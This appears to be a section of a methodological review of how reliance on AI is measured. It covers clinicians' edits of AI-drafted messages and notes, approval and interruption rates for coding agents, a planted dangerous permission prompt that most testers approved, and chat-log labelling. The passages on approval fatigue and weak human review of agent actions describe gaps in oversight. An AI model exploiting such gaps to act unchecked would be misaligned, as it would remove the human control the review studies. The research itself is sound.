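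PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in such drafts. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each reply before "sending" it.

The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. All but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, according to a passage from the study quoted in Medical Economics, a trade magazine. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

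Doctors who did edit often missed the error too. According to the summary, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. If both ranges are counts for individual drafts, seven to nine doctors sent a given faulty draft untouched, and another four to eight edited it but left the error at least partly in place. Counting edits would not distinguish these four to eight doctors from the five to seven who corrected the error. As with Clover's misleading suggestions, measuring the doctors' judgment would also require knowing what share of the 14 sound drafts they left unedited.

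In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate in advance how much clinicians would edit AI drafts. They compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A language model searched the draft for a match to each sentence in the clinician's reply. Unmatched sentences in the reply counted as expected additions, and unmatched content in the draft counted as expected deletions. A second model assigned each sentence to a theme, such as empathy, questions about symptoms or plans for treatment.

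Three small language models without special training drafted replies to 300 real messages. The drafts contained 26% of the content in the clinicians' replies, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched those replies. Together these give a content score of 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match. The theme score was 0.58. The drafts often covered the right themes but rarely contained what the clinician would have written. Counting changed characters wouldn't reveal this difference.

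Dartmouth's article about this research, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), reports that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing their own replies. The comparison doesn't establish this, because no clinician edited the drafts. Two good doctors would also answer the same message differently, and a doctor may happily send a reply they wouldn't have written.

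### Clinical notes

Other software listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports that doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 notes and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology. These figures cover only 13% of the notes in the pilot because the vendor's measure wasn't available for the rest.

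A single percentage can also hide whether doctors deleted the AI's text or added to it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), the AI wrote 44,589 words for 248 notes. Doctors deleted 2,274 of them and added 18,140 of their own. They kept 95% of the AI's text, which suggests heavy reliance, but the words they added or deleted equaled 46% of the drafts' length, which suggests a lot of rewriting. Both figures may be a little off, since the final notes were reported to be about 6,300 words shorter than these counts imply, and some deletions may be missing.

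In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined what 73 clinicians changed in 200 edited notes. A word-level comparison found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which the researchers grouped into 713 passages. Eight coders then classified each passage. Of the passages, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication, and only 7.2% a change of tone or certainty. The coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57).

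In one example, a clinician changed an instruction for Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to "500 mg" twice a day. In the record's notation, this change takes 6 edits over 19 characters, a ratio of 0.32. Under the rule for Copilot suggestions, the instruction would count as mostly unchanged.

Most of these edits concerned facts, but that doesn't mean most of them corrected errors. When a clinician changes "cramping" to "cramping at night", the draft may have been correct but too vague. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) found that clinicians corrected errors and restored missing details, but also rewrote text to suit the conventions of their specialty and to withstand scrutiny from insurers and lawyers. Some used the AI only for sections where they considered it reliable, so their low edit rates would reflect careful choice of sections.

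Omissions are a particular problem for edit-based measures. *For the record*, a 2026 review, notes that they may be especially hard for clinicians to spot, because clinicians have to recognize what is absent. If a draft leaves out an allergy and the doctor doesn't notice, the log shows no edit, just as it would for a complete note.

### Good drafts and careless readers

A small edit distance can mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it properly, and a large one can mean that the reader was careful, that they prefer their own style or that the draft was bad. More of the same data won't resolve this, so a hospital with a million notes can estimate its average edit distance very precisely and still not know whether its doctors are catching errors.

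Suppose two doctors each receive the same 20 drafts, five of which contain an error. The first doctor corrects the five faulty drafts and leaves the rest alone. The second changes the greeting in five sound drafts and sends all the faulty ones as they are. Both have edited 25% of their drafts, and if their changes are of similar length, their average edit distance is similar too. The hospital can't tell from these measures which doctor corrected the errors unless it also knows which drafts were faulty.

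| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few edits because the draft was good | An independent reviewer finds few errors or omissions in the draft |
| Few edits because the reader was careless | Known errors remain in the final version, and the reader edits faulty drafts no more than sound ones |
| Many edits because the draft was bad | The reviewer finds errors in the draft that are gone from the final version |
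| Many edits because of taste | The edits leave the facts unchanged, and other readers leave the same passages alone |
| Many edits because the reader was careful | The reader opens the relevant records and edits faulty drafts much more than sound ones |

A doctor who carefully reads a bad draft will make many edits, so a high edit count can reflect both the doctor's care and the draft's poor quality. A reviewer assessing the draft needs something to compare it with, such as a recording of the consultation, or they may miss the same omissions as the doctor.

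A first step that takes less work is to give the same drafts to several people. If one person edits every draft heavily while the others barely change them, the edits probably reflect that person's habits. If everyone rewrites the same paragraph, the problem is probably in the paragraph. A passage that nobody changes may be correct, or everyone may have missed the same mistake, so someone still has to check a sample of the unedited text.

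## Approvals, interruptions and corrections in agent and chat logs

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running commands, and the user can step in at several points. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The developer approves nine commands and refuses one, interrupts the agent once because it is editing the wrong file, and corrects it once by reporting that the first fix doesn't work. They then commit 80 of the agent's 120 lines to the project's version history. The approval rate is 90%, and the survival rate, the share of the agent's lines that the developer kept, is 67%. Each of these measures covers a different decision, and a developer can be careful about one but not another.

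Approving an action differs from accepting code because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because people who use agents heavily hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The survey relies on self-reports and a sample that wasn't intended to be representative, but it is a reason to count approvals separately from edits.

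### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, sells a coding agent called Claude Code. When the company published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent by default asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users could also let it run without any manual approval, which the company calls full auto-approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. It counted interruptions by turn, which is the period from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.

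| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise the agent as they get used to it. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A reader who saw only the first row might instead conclude that people stop supervising, and one who saw only the second might conclude that they trust the agent less or that it works worse for them.

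That explanation is plausible, but it means a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily reflect closer attention. Suppose two users each object to something in nine of 100 turns. The first approves actions by hand, refuses four of the objectionable ones when asked, and interrupts the other five times. The second uses auto-approval, so has no prompts to refuse and interrupts all nine times. If the log counts refusals separately, their interruption rates are 5% and 9%, although they caught the same number of problems.

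The number of actions in a turn also affects comparisons of interruption rates. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a prompt typically set off about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and long-standing users of the product differed by as much, new users who interrupted 5% of turns would make one interruption per 100 actions, and long-standing users who interrupted 9% would make 0.75 per 100. The long-standing users would then interrupt more turns but a smaller share of actions. Expertise in a task isn't the same as experience with Claude Code, so this example is only an illustration.

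Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than objecting to its work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. The number of interruptions also depends on how often the agent stops to ask a question, because the user then doesn't have to interrupt it. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

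It is also unclear how far individual users changed. The data on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, in which case the rise partly reflects who kept using the product. Anthropic adds that new users begin with manual approval because it is the default, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

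Approvals also don't show people's reasons. Users may turn on auto-approval because they trust the agent or because they are tired of clicking. The February study interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign of growing trust. Anthropic's post about its permission system describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Some of its participants had stopped reviewing the information on screen because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of it.

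### Approval rates and a planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The company published these figures to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check by default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works poorly.

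Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that an approval rate of about 97% suggests many users click without reviewing. The rate alone can't establish that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous commands will approve 99.9% of all commands. Real users refuse far more, about 30 in 1,000, but a user could refuse 30 harmless commands and still approve the dangerous one.

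The comparison with plans shows that users don't simply accept everything. However, a plan contains choices about what to build and how, and users may reject one because they want a different approach. They have much less to disagree with in a request to list the files in a folder. People may therefore reject more plans even if they read plans and permission prompts equally carefully.

Anthropic planted an error to test directly whether people notice danger. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

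Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, but it doesn't include how often the same testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused 3% of them, as users of the product did, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse the dangerous command, so at least some were reading. After 50 prompts, a refusal rate of 5% would be barely higher than the rate for ordinary commands.

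The testers weren't working in their own codebases and had no data to lose, so they risked nothing by approving without reading. Developers may be more careful with their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The fall over the session is also based on comparing different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Those who had reached 50 prompts may have been working faster from the start. Fatigue is a natural explanation, but testing it properly would require randomizing when each person sees the command.

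### How much agent-written code reaches the commit

Developers approve an agent's action before it happens, and their commits later record what they kept. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs from developers who use Entire, a tool that records coding-agent sessions and links them to the resulting commits. The September 2026 version of the dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories (project folders that anyone can read).

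The researchers replayed every file change the agent made, in order, and labeled each line according to whether the agent had written it. They then compared the result with the commit and calculated two rates:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent produced

survival rate = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left when the agent had finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then replaces 20 of them. It has produced 120 lines, of which 100 are left. If the developer commits 70 of those unchanged, coding efficiency is 58% (70 of 120) and the survival rate is 70% (70 of 100). Coding efficiency counts the agent's rewriting as waste, even though the agent often rewrites code because the user asked for something different. The survival rate covers only what the developer did with the finished output.

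In the September version, coding efficiency is 59.4% and the survival rate is 65.4%. Both rates count a line as surviving only if it remains as the agent wrote it, whereas edit distance gives partial credit for a line with small changes.

In the first release, from April 2026, the survival rate was highest, at 64.6%, in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. It was 44.1% in sessions where the agent and the developer both contributed. The researchers warn that the higher rate may reflect better-targeted output or less scrutiny by the user.

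They also ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit, which gives some evidence that doesn't depend on what users accepted. In the April release, vibe-coded commits introduced 0.76 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.14 for jointly written code. This makes it less likely that vibe-coded lines survived simply because they were better. But vibe-coded commits also fixed more vulnerabilities (0.52 against 0.08 per 1,000 lines), so they may have involved more security-related code.

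Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in April to 59.4% in September. The growth of vibe coding, from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months, may explain part of this rise. It can't explain all of it, because efficiency within vibe coding was 59.0% in the April release, so even if every session had been vibe coding, the April rates would have given an average slightly below September's.

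Better agents may account for much of the rest, but the sessions also came from different people and products. The dataset more than tripled, the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%. To isolate an improvement in the agents, researchers would have to follow the same developers doing similar work.

Both rates probably overstate how useful agents are, because a developer who abandons the agent's work may never commit anything, in which case the log never enters the dataset. The rates could also understate usefulness if developers delete the agent's lines and rewrite the same idea elsewhere, but this error seems smaller. When the researchers examined 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted passages didn't reappear in the commit in any form.

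### Counting corrections

Baumann and colleagues also measured how often users object. In the September version, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they pushed back after it had finished, a total of 50.2%. In the April version, the figures were about 5%, 39% and 44%.

Pushback includes correcting the agent, rejecting its work, reporting that something is broken and changing the requirements partway through. A user who thinks of a better idea after seeing a good result can therefore count as pushing back. A turn without pushback is also ambiguous, since the agent may have done well or the user may have missed a mistake.

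A program can count interruptions directly from the log, but deciding whether a message is pushback requires reading it in context. The researchers used a small language model for this and tested it on 100 messages that two people had labeled. The model assigned the correct one of four categories to 67% of the messages and correctly identified whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. When the two people labeled 90 messages independently, they agreed on whether a message was pushback 94% of the time. A larger model scored somewhat higher than the small one (83%), but the researchers chose the small one because each label requires processing the whole conversation up to that point, which makes large models expensive.

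An error rate of 21% makes the measured pushback rate of 45.7% very uncertain. If that error rate holds across the dataset, the true pushback rate could be anywhere from about 25%, if all the errors are false alarms, to about 67%, if they are all missed cases. Errors in the two directions probably cancel out to some extent, so the true rate is likely to be nearer the middle. But the rise of almost seven points in pushback since April is small compared with this uncertainty, and a change in the kinds of messages could produce it without any change in how often users object.

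The definition of an objection matters even more to estimates of how often users correct agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only when the developer's messages showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. In sessions run from the command line, most of which came from SWE-chat, they found about 0.05 breakdowns per turn. The pushback rate in SWE-chat's April release was nearly eight times as high. The two results don't contradict each other, because one breakdown can last for several messages and Tang and colleagues required quoted evidence for each breakdown.

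Tang and colleagues also show how readily a language model over-reports problems. Their first pass, with GPT-5.4, produced 29,896 supposed breakdowns. In some, the model had labeled behavior inappropriate although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Others relied on facts that weren't in the log. A second pass kept only 53.9% of the cases. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

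The count excluded problems that developers fixed without comment. Developers can correct a small mistake in their editor faster than they can describe it, but they are more likely to complain when an agent keeps ignoring an instruction. Ignored instructions therefore look more common in the logs, relative to small coding errors, than they really are. About 91% of the breakdowns also had no visible resolution in the logs.

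### Fact-checking and questioning in chats

Ordinary chatbots have no commands to approve, so researchers look for signs of checking in what users write. The AI Fluency Index, which Anthropic (2026) published in February, covers 9,830 multi-turn conversations on Claude.ai, its chat website. Anthropic started from a list of 24 behaviors that it considers part of using AI well. Only 11 of them can appear in a chat. For each conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a yes-or-no question about each of the 11.

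In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in these conversations gave more instructions but did less visible checking.

| What users did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
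| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

Anthropic suggests that users may see a polished result as finished. It also gives two less worrying explanations. Factual accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and users may check artifacts outside the conversation, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Artifacts are easier to test in these ways than plain-text answers, so more of the checking is probably missing from the chat logs. If so, the decline could appear even if people checked artifacts more.

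A chat log contains only the checks that users mention, and those are often the ones that found a problem. Someone who tests a program and finds that it works has little reason to go back and say so.

The yes-or-no labels create another difficulty, because a longer conversation offers more chances for any behavior to appear. If a user questions the AI's reasoning in 5% of messages, a three-message conversation has a 14% chance of including at least one such question, and a 12-message conversation has a 46% chance. This may partly explain why users who refined the work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. It doesn't readily explain the decline with artifacts, since users refined their work more often in those conversations.

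Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, classified 249,834 Claude.ai conversations by what people mainly did with the answers, such as using them directly, adapting them, critiquing them or rejecting them. Direct use fell from 21% of conversations about trivial, reversible tasks to 13% of those with the highest stakes. Adaptation was the most common category at every level of stakes, and rejection never exceeded 2%.

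The direction of the trend is reassuring, but a chat log ends before the user pastes the text anywhere, so "direct use" is a guess based on the conversation. Shao and colleagues point out that unmodified use is probably even rarer than they measured, because people may edit the text later. But a user who asks for three rounds of changes and then sends the result without reading it would probably count as adapting or critiquing.

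### How a language model labels conversations

Both chat studies used a tool that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes questions, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers them for every conversation. The tool tallies multiple-choice and numerical answers. It groups open-ended answers by similarity, and Claude describes each group. To protect privacy, the tool drops groups that are too small, and nobody reads the underlying conversations.

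Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the model will answer a question even when the conversation gives no basis for an answer. Asked about a user's attitude to running, it might infer that someone who wanted book recommendations prefers to sit still. If a question asks for a problem and doesn't allow "none" as an answer, every conversation will seem to have a problem.

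Researchers can reduce these errors by checking a sample by hand, but the samples are often small. For each of their questions, Shao and colleagues labeled 10 conversations from a public dataset and compared their labels with the model's. The model was right 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until it matched their labels on all the sampled conversations. Because they tuned the instructions on those same conversations, the perfect score is a poor guide to accuracy on others. Even a perfect score on 10 new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%.

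Researchers can also compare the labels with events that the product records automatically. In the study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, more than 90% of the sessions that the model labeled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This comparison works well for visible actions, but the product can't automatically record whether a user read something carefully. The sessions may also be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth, according to the study.

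Labeling errors can also be biased in one direction. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its API, the interface other companies use to build on Claude. When staff checked Claude's labels, it was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes said a human was involved when none was. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. A larger sample wouldn't remove this bias, because Claude would make the same error there.

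### Which users and products the logs cover

SWE-chat covers developers who work on public projects and chose to publish their sessions. They are likely to be early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. Programmers in a bank or a hospital, who can't publish their logs, may supervise agents differently. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers give their agents varied much more between developers than between activities, so an average can depend strongly on which developers are sampled.

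Anthropic's data cover many more users, but only users of its own products, which change quickly. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. From October 2025 to April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have supervised less closely, or the agent may have improved and needed less correction.

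A product change can alter what a logged event means. Until August 2026, a session without manual approvals usually meant that the user had opted out of them. Manual approval is no longer the default on several plans, so such a session may now mean only that the user kept the default settings. Approval rates from before and after the change aren't comparable, even for the same person.

Outside researchers have few ways to examine any of this. In a 2026 pilot program, Anthropic let three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Shao and colleagues' study came out of this program. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, material that could aid misuse, and accuracy, but the groups were free to publish findings the company disliked.

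The groups received only totals and descriptions of categories, so they couldn't follow a single conversation from a user's request to what the user did with the answer. The pilot also excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it missed much of the use of AI inside companies. The groups could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but its conversations are more casual and creative than those on Claude.ai. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to its own users' conversations.

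## Measuring reliance when there is no right answer

Overreliance rates, RAIR and RSR all require a correct answer for every decision, but many tasks people give to assistants have none. The recorded answer may be only a stand-in for what matters, several answers may be acceptable, or the user may not know what they want until they see some drafts. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied reliance in tasks with fixed answers, and that measures suited to generative AI have received very little study.

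### When the recorded answer is a proxy

Suppose a judge is deciding whether to release a 17-year-old before trial. An AI tool rates the defendant as high risk because young people are more likely to be arrested again. The judge considers young people less culpable and releases the defendant anyway. If police then arrest the defendant again, a researcher will score the release as underreliance.

Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) argue in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that this kind of score can be misleading. The tool predicts re-arrest, while the judge weighs culpability and danger to society. Re-arrest is a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Proxies are common where institutions use such tools.

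| Decision | What the person is judging | What the data record | How the two can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | Danger to society | Re-arrest | Police arrest some people without good reason and miss some crimes |
| Lending | Creditworthiness | Loan default | A responsible borrower defaults after a natural disaster |
| Diagnosis | Risk of cardiovascular disease | Heart attack | A patient with serious disease hasn't had a heart attack yet |
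| Child welfare | Immediate danger to a child | Placement in foster care within two years | A child suffers serious abuse but stays with the family |

Suppose a judge overrides 20 "high risk" ratings and police re-arrest 12 of the people released. If re-arrest is the proxy for dangerousness, the judge wrongly rejected the advice 12 times. If five of those arrests were for minor offenses that posed no danger, the count drops to seven. Crimes that police never detected could raise it again. The switch fraction stays the same under each count, but it can't show whether the judge was right to override the tool.

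Judges make mistakes, and a researcher who attributed every override to a bad proxy would never find underreliance. Guerdan and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to distinguish mistaken overrides from those explained by a bad proxy. Without them, an organization may press its staff to follow a tool that predicts the wrong thing.

A decision can also change the outcome that researchers later use to score it. Suppose a tool rates a family as low risk, but a social worker opens an investigation and connects the family with support that prevents abuse. The data then show no abuse, so the tool seems to have been right and the social worker seems to have underrelied on it.

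In other cases, the decision determines whether there is any outcome to record. If a judge follows a "high risk" rating and detains the defendant, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Outcomes exist only for the "high risk" defendants the judge released against the tool's advice. The data on these ratings can therefore show underreliance but not overreliance, even if the judge follows the tool far too often.

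Laboratory studies have mostly avoided these difficulties. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the recorded outcome was what people cared about, that the person and the AI had the same information, and that the decision did not affect the outcome. These assumptions are reasonable when people count jellybeans in a photograph, but results from such tasks may not carry over to a court or a welfare office.

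Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing several recorded outcomes. A child welfare agency that records foster placements may also know about later hospital visits or repeat reports about the family. If a social worker's overrides look wrong when judged by foster placements but right when judged by hospital visits, the proxy may be at fault. They also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which people imagine that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. Even with a perfect prediction of re-arrest, a judge would still have to decide how much weight to give the defendant's liberty.

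### Several acceptable answers

Suppose a user writes a good subject line for an email, then switches to a different but equally good one that the assistant suggests. In the scheme of eight combinations described earlier, the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all right, just as they would be if the user's answer had matched the AI's from the start. RAIR and RSR leave this combination out because they are based on the assumption that two right answers must be the same. A user could therefore replace every good subject line they write with an equally good one from the assistant and show no reliance on either score.

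Choosing one subject line as correct would create a different error. Switching would count as overreliance if the researcher chose the user's version, and keeping the original would count as underreliance if the researcher chose the assistant's.

Asking experts to choose doesn't necessarily help. Suppose ten editors all find both subject lines acceptable, but each has to pick one, and seven pick the first. A researcher who uses the majority view as ground truth will then mark the second as wrong. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest asking each rater for a response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable.

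Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models that rated whether online comments were toxic, a question on which people can reasonably disagree. The usual method selects the model that agrees best with a single human label per comment. That model performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected by allowing for several acceptable ratings. The experiment didn't involve people using an assistant, but comparing their answers with single labels would misjudge them too.

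Even when a task has many acceptable answers, some answers are wrong, so planted errors can still be useful. *Tailored to you* (2026) asked people to list unusual uses for a paperclip and offered them 20 AI suggestions, half of which were supposed to be impossible. It measured overreliance as the number of impossible suggestions a person submitted. One of these was "screwing in loose screws", which some people may well have done with a paperclip, so the researchers still had to decide what counted as wrong. The method can be used for facts, such as the false museum price that Liu and colleagues planted in a travel plan, but not for preferences, such as whether to visit a museum or a beach.

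### Goals that form during the conversation

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is formal and neutral. The user dislikes it without knowing why and asks for "a unique tone", but can't answer when the assistant asks which tone. The next draft feels too emotional, and a toned-down version feels too distant. After several more turns, the user realizes they want an essay that reveals something personal but is emotionally restrained.

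A sequential design can't measure this user's reliance, because they had no first answer to record, and weight of advice can't be calculated without one. Edit distance and survival rates are also misleading. If none of the emotional draft's words remain in the final essay, its survival rate is zero, even though reading it helped the user work out what they wanted. Counting rejected drafts would make the conversation look like a series of failures.

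To train and test assistants on such tasks, Kim and colleagues created simulated users with a hidden tree of preferences. A simulated user might start out wanting a poem about an animal, then see a poem about a dog and discover that it wants one about a pet. Simulated users can ask only for what they have already discovered, and an assistant scores points for each preference it helps them discover. This scoring works because the researchers know the whole tree, which nobody can observe in a real conversation.

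The simulation also assumes that users were already inclined toward the preferences they discover and never change their minds afterward. A real person may come to want something because the assistant suggested it. In a test with 75 people, the assistant that Kim and colleagues trained this way produced higher satisfaction and shorter completion times than the alternatives. Satisfaction ratings would be high whether the assistant helped people find out what they wanted or led them to want what it had written.

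### The offloading score

A researcher who can't say whether an answer was right can still ask how much of the work the person handed over. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate this from recordings of people's computers, in four stages:

1. **Record the session.** Software logs clicks and keystrokes and takes screenshots.
2. **Reconstruct the workflow.** The software divides the recording wherever the screen changes noticeably. Language models describe each segment and group the segments into steps, such as "write the countdown code" or "test the timer". The number of steps is *n*.
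3. **Estimate the work without AI.** A language model identifies the steps in which the person used AI. It replaces each one with the steps that an average user would have needed to do the same thing alone. The new total is *m*.
4. **Calculate the share of steps saved.** The offloading score is (*m* − *n*) / *m*.

Suppose a developer builds a timer in six steps and uses AI for two of them (writing the countdown and saving the user's history). The model estimates that each of these two would have taken three steps without AI. With the four unaided steps, the estimated workflow without AI has 4 + 6 = 10 steps. The score is (10 − 6) / 10 = 0.4, meaning the developer avoided an estimated 40% of the steps. Someone who never used AI would score 0.

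To test the score, Padmakumar and colleagues recruited 40 freelance developers, who each built one of four small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four hours. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so if the score is valid, it should be higher in the one-hour group.

| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
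| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of code attributed to AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

Only the offloading score differed clearly between the groups. The one-hour group also reused AI output directly in 25.6% of the interactions that the researchers labeled, compared with 11.9% in the four-hour group.

The comparison doesn't establish that the offloading score is better than counting AI-written code. That count also differed in the expected direction, and with 20 people per group, the gap between p-values of 0.018 and 0.072 could easily be chance. The share of steps that involved AI, a simpler measure from the same recordings, also differed between the groups (16.4% against 9.7%, p = 0.03). So it is unclear how much estimating the work without AI, the most speculative stage, improved the result.

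Time pressure is also an indirect test, because developers with four hours had more time to adjust colors and test features by hand, and every extra unaided step lowers the score. If the developer in the example spends four more steps on colors, *n* rises to 10 and *m* to 14, so the score falls from 0.4 to 0.29 even though the AI did the same work. The one-hour group might therefore have scored higher partly because it had less time for unaided steps.

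### How good is the estimate of working alone?

Padmakumar and colleagues asked 20 of the developers to judge estimated steps from their own sessions. The developers rated more than 85% of them at least 3 out of 5 as reasonable alternatives, but 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and just over 60% received a 4 or 5. The score also depends on the number of steps, and a reasonable list of steps can still be the wrong length.

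In one case from the study, a developer accepted the AI's changes to make a page work on phones. The model replaced this step with nine, including starting the application, testing the layout, running automated checks and saving the changes to the project's history. Developers may need to take those steps even when AI writes the code. If this developer took them later, the estimated workflow would include them twice, once as the developer's own steps and once as work the AI had supposedly saved.

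The estimate also describes an average user. An expert might write in one step what a beginner would need ten steps to work out, but both get the same estimate for the same request. Padmakumar and colleagues chose this approach partly because a single session contains too little information to predict how a particular person would work. They acknowledge that the approach will fit some users better than others.

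Counting steps also treats easy and hard work alike. In the timer example, suppose every step the developer took lasted five minutes, but each of the six steps that the AI replaced would have taken half an hour. The developer would then have avoided 40% of the steps but 85% of the time, because the work took 30 minutes instead of 200. Time is also an imperfect measure of mental effort.

The score stayed stable when the researchers changed the language model or reworded some of the steps, but it could still be wrong, because different models may share the same errors about how people work.

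### Using understanding as the standard

A high offloading score isn't good or bad in itself, so Padmakumar and colleagues paired it with a test of whether developers understood their own programs to decide when reliance was excessive. After finishing, each developer answered ten questions about the program, such as how it stored its history. A language model compared each answer with the code and scored it 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. As an illustration, the researchers set the threshold for sufficient understanding at an average score of 0.33.

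A company could find the offloading score above which developers' understanding of the code usually falls below the level it requires, and treat higher scores as overreliance. It could then flag a risky session without testing the developer. If the company needed its staff to maintain the code for years, it could require better understanding, which would lower the acceptable score.

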